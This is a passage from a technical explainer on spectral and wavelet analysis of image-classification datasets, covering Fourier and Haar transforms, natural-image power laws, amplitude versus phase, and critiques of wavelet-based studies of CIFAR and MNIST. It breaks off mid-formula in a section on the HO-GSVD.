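# Spectral and wavelet analysis of image-classification datasets

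## What do Fourier and wavelet transforms measure in an image?

Fourier analysis and wavelet analysis both describe an image as a sum of simple patterns. Fourier analysis uses waves that run across the whole image, each with its own frequency, while wavelet analysis uses short ripples, each with a size, a place and a direction. Engineers have used both for decades, for image compression and other tasks. In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers began applying them to the large sets of labelled images that classifiers learn from, and to the classifiers themselves, to find out which structure in the images a classifier depends on.

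An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat or truck. Its developers choose a neural network, which is a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a training procedure that changes the parameters step by step until the outputs agree with the labels of a training set. They do not write the classification rules themselves. They then measure accuracy on a test set of images not used in training. A classifier with high test accuracy generalises, at least to images of the same origin. Most of the early experiments used convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small grids of weights over the image and passes its output to the next layer. Later work also covers transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them.

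Two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, recur throughout the literature. The version of ImageNet used in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) has 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes of animals and objects. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Almost none of these numbers helps on its own to tell a cat from a truck. The useful information is in how brightness varies from pixel to pixel.

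### The Fourier transform

Take a greyscale image $X$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. (A colour image gets one transform per channel.) The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform replaces its $HW$ pixel values with $HW$ complex numbers, the Fourier coefficients. In the convention of Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, the formula is

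$$F(k,l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{HW}} \sum_{h,\,w} X(h,w)\, e^{-2\pi i (kw/W + lh/H)},$$

where the sum runs over all the pixels, with rows $h$ and columns $w$ counted from 0. Each coefficient measures how well the image matches one wave, which completes $k$ cycles across the width and $l$ cycles down the height. The coefficient $F(0,0)$ belongs to the wave with no cycles at all, and is simply the mean brightness times $\sqrt{HW}$. It is customary to shift the grid of coefficients so that this one sits in the middle. Distance from the middle then stands for input frequency, that is, how fast brightness changes across the pixels. An image of one uniform grey has only the zero frequency, while a sharp edge contributes to the high ones.

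Each Fourier coefficient $F(k,l)$ is a complex number with a size and an angle. The squared size, $|F(k,l)|^2$, is the power spectrum, which gives the amount of variation in the image at each frequency. The angle is the phase, which determines where the crests of the wave fall. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) writes the phase as $\arctan(I/R)$, where $R$ and $I$ are the real and imaginary parts of the coefficient. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) uses "power spectrum" for $20 \log |F|$, the same quantity on a decibel scale, and leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt{HW}$.

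The power spectrum discards the phase, which carries much of what makes an image recognisable. In 1981 Oppenheim and Lim swapped the phases of two images while keeping each image's coefficient magnitudes. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) recounts that each hybrid was recognisable as the image that had supplied the phase. Edges and contours appear where many waves line up, and the phase determines where that happens. Shifting an image sideways, with wraparound at its borders, changes the phases but leaves the power spectrum the same.

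Filtering uses the transform to remove part of an image. Jo and Bengio keep every coefficient within a radius $r$ of the centre, set the rest to zero and transform back. This is a low-pass filter with cutoff $r$, and it blurs the image. A high-pass filter keeps the coefficients outside the radius, which leaves mostly edges and fine texture. The two filtered images add up to the original. A claim about "low frequencies" is hard to interpret without the cutoff and the image size. For CIFAR-10, Jo and Bengio chose a radius of 11, which keeps 377 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel. For SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size, they chose 4.25, which keeps only 61. In both cases they judged the contents still easy for a person to recognise, though the filter left visible artefacts.

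### Wavelets

A Fourier wave spans the whole image. A single bright pixel on a black background spreads its energy equally over all frequencies, and only the phases record where it is. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, point out that a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily across the picture, has the same flat spectrum as the bright pixel, although the two look nothing alike. They also point out that a small deformation of an object can greatly change the high-frequency end of its power spectrum. Stretching an image by 5% shifts the frequency of a wave with 2 cycles across the image by about a tenth of a cycle, but shifts that of a wave with 40 cycles by about two cycles, which moves its energy to different coefficients.

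A wavelet transform measures frequency less precisely than a Fourier transform, but it also shows where in the image the variation occurs. It uses a small waveform whose values sum to zero, so an evenly lit patch gives no response. Stretching the waveform sets its scale, rotating it sets its orientation, and sliding it over the image sets its position. At each setting, the transform multiplies the waveform by the pixels beneath it and adds up the products. The sum, called a wavelet coefficient, measures how strongly the image varies at that scale, orientation and position.

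The directional wavelets that Bruna and Mallat use overlap one another and do not necessarily describe an image compactly. The Haar and Daubechies families, which are more common in work on datasets, produce as many coefficients as there are pixels (leaving aside the treatment of borders). *WavPool* (McDermott, Voetberg and Nord, 2023) describes the Haar version step by step. The transform cuts the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and replaces each block with one smooth coefficient and three detail coefficients, which record left-right, top-bottom and diagonal differences. The smooth coefficients form an image half as wide and half as high, and the transform repeats the same step on that image. A 32 by 32 image takes five levels and produces $3 \times (256 + 64 + 16 + 4 + 1) + 1 = 1{,}024$ coefficients, one for each pixel. The lone bright pixel, which affected every Fourier coefficient,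 affects only 16 of these.

### A worked example

Consider one block with 9 and 7 in its top row and 5 and 3 in its bottom row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 7 \\ 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its four Haar coefficients are

- smooth: $(a+b+c+d)/2 = 12$
- left minus right: $(a-b+c-d)/2 = 2$
- top minus bottom: $(a+b-c-d)/2 = 4$
- diagonal: $(a-b-c+d)/2 = 0$

The block gets darker from left to right and, twice as strongly, from top to bottom, and it has no diagonal pattern. The same kind of sum recovers the pixels. For example, the top left pixel is $(12 + 2 + 4 + 0)/2 = 9$. On a block this small, the Fourier transform gives the same four numbers. The two transforms differ on larger images, where Haar treats each block separately.

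The pixels and the coefficients have the same sum of squares, which signal processing calls energy. The pixels give $81 + 49 + 25 + 9 = 164$, and the coefficients give $144 + 4 + 16 + 0 = 164$. Aflalo, Finder and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Wavelet Convolutions via I/O-Aware Reformulation*, prove that the matrix $\mathbf{H}$ of this transform equals its own transpose and its own inverse, so $\|\mathbf{H}x\|^2 = x^\top \mathbf{H}^\top \mathbf{H} x = \|x\|^2$ for any block $x$. Such a transform is called orthonormal, meaning that each of its patterns has energy one and no pattern contains any part of another. Dividing by 4 instead of 2 would turn the smooth coefficient into the block's mean, 6, but would not preserve energy, because the squares of the coefficients would add up to 41.

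The wavelet transform also preserves distances between images, because the same identity holds for the difference of two blocks. A second block, with 8 and 8 above 4 and 4, has coefficients 12, 0, 4 and 0. Each of its four pixels differs by 1 from the matching pixel in the first block, so the distance between the blocks is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Only one coefficient differs, by 2, so the distance between the coefficients is also 2. The Fourier transform in Jo and Bengio's convention preserves distances too.

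An orthonormal transform therefore rearranges the information in an image without adding any. Any method that depends only on distances, such as giving each test image the label of its nearest training image, returns the same answers before and after the transform. Yousefzadeh and Huang (2020), in *Using Wavelets and Spectral Methods to Study Patterns in Image-Classification Datasets*, report more than 97% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from a rule that compares each test image's distance to the convex hull of each digit's training images (the set of all their weighted averages). An older and different method on raw pixels had reached about 94%, and they present the improvement as a clear benefit of wavelet space. But a complete orthonormal transform leaves distances to a convex hull unchanged, so the same rule would score the same on pixels. The improvement comes from the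 rule, or from some selection or rescaling of the coefficients.

The choice of description can still matter to a neural network. McDermott and colleagues trained small networks on 4,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images. After tuning, their network on Haar coefficients reached 38.6% accuracy, against 35.2% for a small convolutional network and 27.9% for a fully connected one on pixels. Their transform is lossless and adds no information, so the gain must come from how the network processes the coefficients. It processes each scale and orientation in its own layer and then pools the results.

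### Selecting, thresholding and taking absolute values

Most analyses do not stop at the transform, and the guarantees above lapse as soon as they go further.

Selection keeps a fixed set of coefficients and drops the rest, as a low-pass filter does. The energy lost equals the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients, and distances between images can shrink but not grow. In the worked example, dropping the left-right coefficient turns the first block into the second. If two classes differed only in that coefficient, dropping it would make them indistinguishable. The selection rule may also have little to do with the labels. Yousefzadeh and Huang keep 3,000 coefficients per image when they compare the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. They choose these coefficients for linear independence, which their matrix method requires, so some may not help distinguish cats from dogs.

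Thresholding keeps only the coefficients above some size, so different images keep different coefficients. It suppresses faint noise well, but it can also increase the difference between two images. With a threshold of 3, coefficients of 2.9 and 3.1 become 0 and 3.1, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 3.1.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each coefficient. If we swap the top and bottom rows of the worked block, the coefficients become 12, 2, −4 and 0. The distance between the two blocks is 8 in both pixels and coefficients, but their coefficients have identical absolute values. Bruna and Mallat discard the sign deliberately because they want a description that stays the same when an object moves. The average of a wavelet coefficient over all positions is uninformative, since the waveform sums to zero and the average is therefore always zero. They show that no linear operation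 that moves along with the image can fix this, so they average absolute values instead, as the first step of what they call a scattering transform. The power spectrum similarly discards phase by squaring the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients. Findings about power spectra or averaged absolute values therefore apply to a reduced version of the images.

### Input frequency and function frequency

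"Frequency" has a second meaning in this literature. Input frequency describes how fast brightness changes across the pixels of a single image, while function frequency describes how fast a model's output changes as its input moves through the space of all possible images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) define both in *Frequency Principle*, where they call function frequency "response frequency" and warn readers not to confuse the two. For the 784-pixel images of MNIST, the function has 784 inputs, so its Fourier transform has 784 frequency axes, one for each pixel. High function frequency means that a small change to some pixel values may flip the output.

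The two can vary independently. Suppose a model multiplies the image by a fine checkerboard and adds up the products. It responds only to the highest input frequency, yet its output is a straight-line function of the pixels, about as smooth as functions get. Suppose another model computes the sine of a thousand times the mean brightness. It ignores everything except the zero input frequency, but its output swings wildly as the picture brightens. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues built a test signal in which both frequencies appear as separate dials:

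$$S(X) = \alpha\,\bigl(1 + \sin(2\pi f \langle X, V_k\rangle)\bigr).$$

Here $V_k$ is an image of a single wave with input frequency $k$, and the angle brackets denote the sum of its pixel-by-pixel products with $X$. The parameter $f$ sets how fast $S$ oscillates as the image changes in the direction of $V_k$, and the constant $\alpha$ keeps $S$ between 0 and 1.

The distinction matters most for the claim that neural networks learn low frequencies first. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) and Xu and colleagues' work on the *Frequency Principle* established this claim for function frequency, showing that networks fit the smooth part of a target function before its rapid variations. Whether networks learn from blurry image content before fine texture is a separate question that these results do not answer. Papers often make both claims together. Li and colleagues, for instance,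 separate the two meanings of frequency correctly but then attribute the same low-to-high principle to both.

Function frequency is also much harder to measure. A function of 3,072 variables cannot be sampled densely enough to take its Fourier transform, so researchers use proxies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use two. In the first, they add a signal like $S$ to the training labels and observe how readily a network learns it. In the second, they blend one image gradually into another, typically in 50 to 100 steps, record a trained network's outputs at each step, and compute the share of the variation in those outputs that is high-frequency.

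### Three kinds of evidence

Some studies compute statistics from images and labels alone, without a trained model. For example, Yousefzadeh and Huang decompose the wavelet coefficients of cat and dog images into common patterns and compare how strongly each pattern is present in each class. Such statistics can show that the images contain class-related structure that a model could use, but not that any particular network uses it, since a dataset usually offers several cues to the same label. Finding no difference in one statistic also doesn't rule out such structure, because two classes with identical power spectra may still differ plainly in phase, as the bright point and the chirp do.

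Other studies alter the training data and retrain the network. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) describes a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) trained on images whose Fourier coefficients all had size 1, so that only the phase varied. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was only 6.8% lower, so phase alone is nearly enough for a network of that design to learn the task. But retraining produces a new network, and because this one was never trained on the usual coefficient sizes, it may well have learned cues that an ordinary network neglects. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. And because the method changes the training data, it cannot isolate the effect of other changes to those data, such as augmentation with distorted copies, a limitation that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge for their label-noise test.

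Probing changes the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. Li and colleagues gave filtered CIFAR-10 images to a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. In several examples, the network classified the high-pass version the same way as the original but classified the low-pass version differently, even though the low-pass version looks much more like the original to a person. This is direct evidence of how that network behaves, but it is harder to interpret, because filtered images resemble nothing in the training set. A network may fail on them because they are unfamiliar as well as because filtering has removed information it needs. Blends of two photographs raise the same concern, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that future work should use paths that stay closer to natural images.

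A single experiment can mix these kinds of evidence. Jo and Bengio trained networks on unfiltered, low-pass or randomly filtered images, tested each network on all three versions, and found gaps in accuracy of up to 28%. When the training and test images have the same filter, the accuracy indicates whether the remaining frequencies are enough for the task. When a network trained on unfiltered images is tested on filtered ones, the experiment is a probe, and low accuracy may mean that the network relies on the missing frequencies or only that the filtered images look unlike its training images.

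## How do the spectra of image datasets differ from class to class?

Photographs of very different subjects have much the same power spectrum. Power is greatest at the lowest frequencies and falls roughly as one over the frequency squared. Class-average spectra (the mean over all images that share a label) therefore have similar shapes, and they often differ from each other much less than individual images of the same class do.

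### The power law

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, analysed six photographs of outdoor scenes in England and Greece, none of which contained buildings or roads. He digitised each at 256 by 256 pixels and averaged its spectrum over all directions. In all six, the amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$, so the power, which is the amplitude squared, fell roughly as $1/f^2$. He named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions to this pattern, and warned that his six scenes might be a biased sample.

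His explanation for the pattern starts from viewing distance. If a photographer steps back to $a$ times the distance, everything in the picture shrinks by the factor $a$, and a pattern with $f$ cycles across the image now has $af$. The energy that lay between frequencies $f$ and $nf$ moves to the band between $af$ and $anf$. Suppose that pictures have the same statistics at every distance. Then the band from $f$ to $nf$ must hold the same energy wherever it starts. The coefficients of frequency $f$ lie on a circle of circumference $2\pi f$ around the centre of the spectrum, so if each has power $g(f)$, the condition is

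$$\int_{f}^{nf} g(u)\, 2\pi u \, du = K \quad \text{for every } f,$$

and its solution is $g(f) = k/f^2$. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so under this law every octave holds the same energy. If the power falls as $1/f^{\alpha}$ with some other exponent $\alpha$, the energy in the octave from $f$ to $2f$ is proportional to $f^{2-\alpha}$. An exponent below 2 favours fine detail, and an exponent above 2 favours coarse structure.

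Larger collections confirm the average and show how much single images vary around it. Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001), in *Natural image statistics for computer graphics*, took 133 outdoor photographs from a calibrated database of about 4,000. They found a mean exponent of 1.88 with a standard deviation of 0.42, close to the 1.87 and 0.43 already known for the database. Exponents of 1.5 and 2.3 are therefore both ordinary, since each is within one standard deviation of the mean.

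### What the law means for a 32 by 32 image

An image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has four octaves between frequencies 1 and 16. Counting the coefficients in each ring of the centred spectrum, and giving each a power of exactly $1/f^2$, produces these shares:

| Octave (cycles across the image) | Coefficients | Share of coefficients | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 1% | 30% |
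| 2 to 4 | 36 | 5% | 25% |
| 4 to 8 | 148 | 19% | 23% |
| 8 to 16 | 600 | 76% | 22% |

Each octave has about a quarter of the energy, though the shares are not exactly equal because the lowest rings contain so few coefficients. The top octave has three quarters of the coefficients, so each is weak. A typical coefficient in the lowest octave has about 100 times the power of one in the highest.

These shares vary a good deal with the exponent. The octave formula above gives a top-octave share of about 40% of the energy for an image with an exponent of 1.46, one standard deviation below Reinhard and colleagues' mean, and about 18% for an image with an exponent of 2.30, one standard deviation above it.

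The law also explains why the literature often calls noise that is independent from pixel to pixel "high-frequency", even though it has the same expected power at every frequency. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) state in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that they use "high" and "low" relative to natural images. Independent noise puts about three quarters of its energy into the top octave of a small image, while a photograph has less than a quarter of its energy there.

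### Differences between kinds of scene

For a class $c$ with $n_c$ images, the class-average spectrum is

$$S_c(k,l) = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \in c} |F_i(k,l)|^2 .$$

$S_c$ averages the squared Fourier amplitudes of the images in a class, so it measures how much they vary at each frequency and direction, wherever in the picture the variation occurs. Averaging the images before taking the spectrum would lose most of the fine structure, because edges in different places cancel. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation (the average product of two pixel values at a given offset), so $S_c$ contains only second moments. Work on scaling laws starts from the same second moments, taken over whole datasets.

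The direction of a spectrum's energy often distinguishes scenes better than the exponent does. Brightness changes from top to bottom across a horizon, which adds energy along the vertical axis of the spectrum. Tree trunks add energy along the horizontal axis, and a street of buildings adds to both. Reinhard and colleagues found peaks near the horizontal and vertical in their outdoor photographs and in 30 computer-generated pictures with detailed modelling, most of which showed indoor scenes. A second group of 18 simpler computer-generated pictures had the vertical peaks but little power in horizontal directions.

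The average exponents of the three groups were much closer together: 1.88 for the photographs, 1.92 for the detailed renderings and 1.97 for the simple ones. The gap of 0.09 between the photographs and the simple renderings is about a fifth of the standard deviation among the photographs. If exponents in both groups followed bell curves with that same spread, guessing the group from the exponent alone would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Overall contrast separated the two groups of renderings more clearly, since it was about ten times as high in the detailed ones. However, the researchers had sorted the renderings by eye and suspected that a preference for high contrast had influenced their judgement.

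They also found that changing the softness of the shadows in one rendered room shifted the exponent by about 0.02, while changing the roughness of an artificial mountain landscape varied it from 1.40 to 2.40. The shapes in a scene evidently affect its spectrum far more than the details of its lighting, which is encouraging for identifying image content from spectra.

Researchers disagree about how much content one can read from these spectra. Torralba and Oliva (2003) studied scene categories in *Statistics of Natural Image Categories*, and Jo and Bengio cite work of this kind as evidence that image statistics can predict whether an object is present in a natural scene. Experiments with people have given mixed results. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, proposed that the results differ because some experiments used finer categories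 than others. Under their hypothesis, amplitude without position does not help people tell a highway from a street, but may help them tell a natural scene from a man-made one. This fits how the spectrum works, because natural and man-made scenes differ in how much of their structure is horizontal and vertical, whereas highways and streets both have long straight edges and differ mainly in where those edges are.

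An image's spectrum can depend as much on the type of picture as on its subject. Redies, Hasenstein and Denzler (2007) found in *Fractal-like image statistics in visual art* that graphic art shares the scale-invariant spectrum of natural scenes, but that the other kinds of image they tested do not. Object datasets such as ImageNet mix landscapes, close-ups and isolated objects on plain backgrounds, often in proportions that differ between classes.

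### Spectra of CIFAR-10

Published spectra of object datasets commonly pool all the classes. Yin and colleagues averaged $|F|$ over all the CIFAR-10 validation images and found the expected concentration at low frequencies. This average cannot show whether the spectra of frogs differ from those of ships. It also averages amplitudes instead of powers, which gives less weight to the few images with very strong coefficients. Researchers who look for frequency shortcuts, however, compare the average spectra of individual classes to decide which frequencies to test.

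*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* compares amplitude spectra from CIFAR-10 with those from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 other categories. It plots them using t-SNE, a method that places similar data points near each other on a flat map. The two sets of points overlap at low, middle and high frequencies and form no visible groups. The evidence is weak in one respect, since a flat map of high-dimensional data can hide a difference that a trained classifier would find. But it does count against the idea that each category has an obvious spectral signature.

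There is reason to expect some spectral differences between the CIFAR-10 classes. Reinhard and colleagues note that the second-order statistics of sky are very different from those of trees. Aeroplanes usually have sky behind them and deer usually have vegetation, so their class-average spectra should differ even if the aeroplanes and deer themselves contributed nothing. A classifier that used this difference would be recognising backgrounds. Jo and Bengio make a similar point about recognition algorithms in general, citing earlier researchers' suspicion that these algorithms rely heavily on background features.

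### Marks left by resizing, compression and cameras

An image's spectrum also depends on the camera and on how the image was processed. Field photographed a point of light with the same camera and film he used for his scenes, measured how much the system blurred it, and corrected his spectra for that blur. Makers of large web datasets cannot make this correction because their images come from thousands of unknown cameras. Lens blur reduces power at high frequencies, while sensor noise and the sharpening that many cameras apply increase it. For this reason, Reinhard and colleagues left the upper half of the frequency range out of their estimates.

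Resizing has a larger effect. Enlarging a picture from 16 to 32 pixels across by smooth interpolation adds no detail, so the top octave, which would hold about 22% of the energy in a typical photograph, is almost empty. Shrinking a picture can add false energy at lower frequencies, an effect called aliasing. A wave with 20 cycles across the image is too fine for 32 pixels to represent, and its samples are identical to those of a wave with 12 cycles. It therefore appears as the slower wave unless the software blurs the picture before shrinking it.

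Reinhard and colleagues measured how aliasing affects the exponent, using a rendered room. The exponent was 2.23 with one light sample per pixel and 2.36 with 64 samples, which suppress aliasing. This difference of 0.13 is larger than the 0.09 that separated outdoor photographs from simple renderings, so someone who compared two classes without knowing how the images were produced could easily mistake an effect of aliasing for a difference in content.

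In the same study, converting the rendered room to JPEG at various quality levels changed the exponent by less than 1%, unless the software also smoothed the image. But the test could hardly have shown a large effect. JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strengths of those waves, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. The researchers fitted their line to only the lowest 127 frequencies of an image 512 pixels wide, which leaves out the top octave, from 128 to 256 cycles across the image. Any visible block borders repeat every 8 pixels, so they add energy at 64, 128, 192 and 256 cycles. Only the peak at 64 falls inside the fitted range, and one narrow peak barely moves a straight line through 127 points. A classifier that sees all the pixels can also use the frequencies that the fit left out.

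Processing every image in the same way gives a classifier no information about the label, but a trained network can still come to depend on that processing. Jo and Bengio applied the same filter to every class, and their networks lost accuracy on images with a different filter. Processing that differs between classes does give information about the label. Suppose that a dataset's pictures of one bird species come mostly from professional photographers, and those of another from small, heavily compressed thumbnails. The class-average spectra will then differ at high frequencies, and a network could separate the two species by sharpness. Doing so would improve its accuracy on a test set collected in the same way.

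One can check whether source resolution might explain a difference between class spectra by shrinking all images, with proper blurring, to a size below that of the smallest original and comparing the spectra again. If the difference disappears, it was in the high frequencies, which source resolution also affects. Comparing classes within a single source, such as one website or one camera model, is a stronger check, but few datasets include the records needed to do so.

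### Amplitude against phase

Everything so far concerns the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) set the magnitude of every coefficient of a picture to one and kept the phases, and the result looked like a high-pass version of the original with added noise. When they instead kept the magnitudes and set the phases to zero, they got a small bright region near the origin on a dark background, which did not resemble the original.

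In a photograph the magnitudes fall roughly as $1/f$, so setting them all to one multiplies each coefficient by about $f$, which amplifies fine detail and any noise. Setting all the phases to zero makes every wave crest at the same pixel, where the waves add up to a bright spot, and elsewhere they largely cancel. In *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981), Oppenheim and Lim showed mathematically that under a variety of conditions, such as when a signal has finite length, the phase alone is enough to reconstruct the signal up to a scale factor.

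The power law also helps to explain why people recognise a hybrid image as the photograph that supplied its phases. If all photographs had exactly the same power spectrum, exchanging the magnitudes of two photographs would change nothing. Natural images have similar spectra, so exchanging their magnitudes changes them moderately, whereas exchanging their phases moves every edge. The demonstration shows that phase carries most of what distinguishes one photograph from another. Some changes of amplitude can still make an image unrecognisable, as blurring can, even though it leaves the phases of the surviving frequencies unchanged.

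*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* makes the opposite claim about convolutional networks, that they rely mainly on amplitude. Its leading example combines the phase of a picture of a revolver with the amplitude of a picture of a jigsaw puzzle. A person can still make out the revolver, but the network classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. The paper shows the same effect for pairs of CIFAR-10 images, and for pairs of house-number images given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. In the house-number pairs, the label that the network had wrongly but confidently assigned to each picture moved with the amplitude.

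These examples show that amplitude can override phase in a standard network, but they were selected, and the paper does not give the share of all swapped test images for which the prediction follows the amplitude. Swapping amplitudes also spreads traces of the donor's texture over the whole picture, and a network trained only on ordinary photographs has not been trained on such mixtures.

The second argument rests on retraining. The researchers split amplitude and phase each into low, middle and high bands, built images from various combinations of these, and trained a ResNet-18 on each version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy changed more when they varied the amplitude than when they varied the phase, so they conclude that the network relies more on amplitude. The design may have favoured this outcome. Where a filter removed an amplitude, they replaced the zero with a one, so that the phase at that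 frequency would still count. But one is a very small amplitude for a low-frequency wave. In a 32 by 32 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the power law implies typical amplitudes of about 50 in the lowest octave and 5 in the highest, in the unscaled transform that the paper uses. Setting the amplitude to one therefore almost eliminates the coarse waves, along with their phase information, whereas removing a band of phases leaves the amplitudes at full strength. One would expect a larger drop in accuracy from removing amplitudes even if the network relied equally on both.

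The paper's training method gives clearer evidence. It combines the phase of one training image with the amplitude of another and keeps the phase donor's label, so that amplitude becomes an unreliable guide to the label. Across four network designs, the method lowered the average error from 5.4% to 5.0% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and from 29.0% to 19.7% on corrupted ones. On ImageNet, it slightly raised a ResNet-50's error on ordinary test images, from 23.9% to 24.4%. In another experiment, a ResNet-18 trained to predict both donors' labels at once became more accurate as the weight on the phase label increased.

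Discouraging a network from using amplitude therefore reduces its accuracy little or not at all on either dataset, which agrees with the small drop in accuracy for the ResNet-50 trained on phase alone. If networks predicted labels mainly from differences between class-average spectra, the drop should have been large. Amplitude may still influence an ordinary network, as the revolver example suggests, because ordinary training does not discourage the network from using a cue that happens to agree with the label.

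## What can a wavelet decomposition find in a dataset before any model is trained?

A wavelet decomposition can reveal near-duplicate images, unusual images and some statistical differences between classes. Most of the evidence comes from two 2020 papers, one by Roozbeh Yousefzadeh alone and one with Furong Huang. Both papers transform every image, usually discard some of the wavelet coefficients, and compare images or classes using the rest. However, many of the findings do not depend on wavelets, because the same methods would give nearly the same results on raw pixels.

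### Near-duplicate images

Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets*, looks for redundant training images. He puts the dataset's wavelet coefficients in a matrix $W$ with one row per image and one column per coefficient. If there are more images than coefficients, he drops columns that are nearly linearly dependent on others. He then groups nearby rows into clusters. When all the images in a cluster have the same label, he keeps the one nearest the centre and treats the rest as redundant. When the labels differ, he keeps every image and calls the group influential, because a classifier has to learn to tell these similar images apart.

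For CIFAR-10, $W$ had 50,000 rows and 3,072 columns, and Yousefzadeh kept all the columns. He set the number of clusters to 47,000, so most clusters held a single image. He based that number on the share of redundant images that Birodkar, Mobahi and Bengio reported in 2019 after clustering the internal outputs of a trained ResNet. He found the same groups of similar images as they did and concluded that wavelets identify similarity in the same way as a trained ResNet-50.

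The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Nearly identical pictures are close together by almost any measure, and Yousefzadeh did not count how many groups the two methods share. The wavelets may also have contributed nothing. The number of columns equals the number of pixel values, as it would for an orthonormal transform, and clustering the full output of such a transform by distance gives the same groups as clustering the pixels. The method takes seconds where training a ResNet takes hours, but the time saved comes from not training a network. Yousefzadeh also did not retrain a classifier without the redundant images, relying instead on the earlier finding that removing such images does not reduce accuracy.

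For CIFAR-100's aquarium fish class, he gives the number of training images as 5,000 in one place and 500 in another. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and his other figures fit that number. He found five pairs of identical images, which leaves 495 distinct ones, and the matrix for the class had a rank of 495, meaning that 495 of its rows were linearly independent. The discrepancy matters because his algorithm is supposed to drop columns only when there are more images than coefficients. He reduced the matrix to 495 columns even though there were only 500 images and 3,072 coefficients. The 495 reflects the number of distinct images, so it is weak evidence of how many coefficients are useful.

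A slower version of the method found the same five pairs using the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of pixel brightness. This agreement supports the identification of the duplicates and again suggests that pixels are enough to find them. Yousefzadeh found that 11% of the 100 test images of aquarium fish had a nearly identical counterpart in the training set. A network could classify those correctly by memorising the training images, which matters to anyone who relies on the test accuracy.

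Similarity to training images did not explain the errors of a strong CIFAR-10 classifier. The model made 65 errors on the 10,000 test images, and 19 of them confused cats with dogs. For one cat misclassified as a dog, the three most similar training images were all cats. The model also correctly classified several cats that were more similar to training images of dogs than of cats. These few examples suggest that the network was not relying on simple distances between images.

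### Selecting coefficients with a rank-revealing QR factorisation

Both papers choose coefficients with a rank-revealing QR factorisation, which orders the columns of a matrix so that the most linearly independent ones come first. A common version picks the longest column, subtracts from every other column its component in that direction, then picks the longest remainder and repeats. Suppose three coefficients take the values $(2,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ over two images. The procedure picks $(2,1)$ first. The remainders of the other two are $(0.4,-0.8)$ and $(-0.4,0.8)$, which have the same length, so it can pick either one next. The last coefficient left then has a remainder of zero, because $(2,1)$ is the sum of the other two.

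The user decides when to stop dropping columns by setting a limit on the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. A very large condition number means that some columns are almost linear combinations of others. The 60,000 training images of MNIST have 784 Haar coefficients each, of which 32 are zero in every image. Yousefzadeh reports that the condition number exceeded $10^{22}$ even without those 32, and that dropping another 200 reduced it to about $10^6$.

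He calls the discarded coefficients completely unhelpful for finding redundant and influential images, but they could still help a classifier. Suppose two coefficients are almost equal in every image, but the second is always slightly larger in one class and slightly smaller in the other. The procedure, which never uses the labels, would drop one as nearly redundant, even though their difference identifies the class perfectly.

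### One matrix per class

Yousefzadeh and Huang use the same selection step before comparing classes. They put the wavelet coefficients of each class $i$ in its own matrix $D_i$, again with one row per image. Before selecting coefficients, they rescale the images so that all have the same coefficient sum. This roughly equalises brightness, although the sum can depend on only some of the pixels. For the Haar block with pixels 9, 7, 5 and 3, the coefficients 12, 2, 4 and 0 add up to 18, which is twice the top left pixel, because the other three pixels cancel out.

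They then factorise all the class matrices together with the higher-order generalised singular value decomposition, or HO-GSVD. Ponnapalli, Saunders and colleagues (2011), in *A Higher-Order Generalized Singular Value Decomposition for Comparison of Global mRNA Expression*, developed it to compare gene activity in two species of yeast and in humans. It writes each matrix as

$$D_i = U_i \Sigma_i V^\top .$$

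The columns $v_k$ of $V$ are patterns that all the classes share. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma_i$ holds the singular values $\sigma_{i,k}$, which measure how strongly pattern $k$ is present in class $i$. Each image in class $i$ is a sum of these patterns, and its row of $U_i\Sigma_i$ gives the amount of each one. If a pattern has a large singular value for dogs and a small one for cats, Yousefzadeh and Huang regard it as a dog pattern.

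The calculation starts from the matrices $A_i = D_i^\top D_i$. For $N$ classes it forms the average

$$S = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left( A_i A_j^{-1} + A_j A_i^{-1} \right)$$

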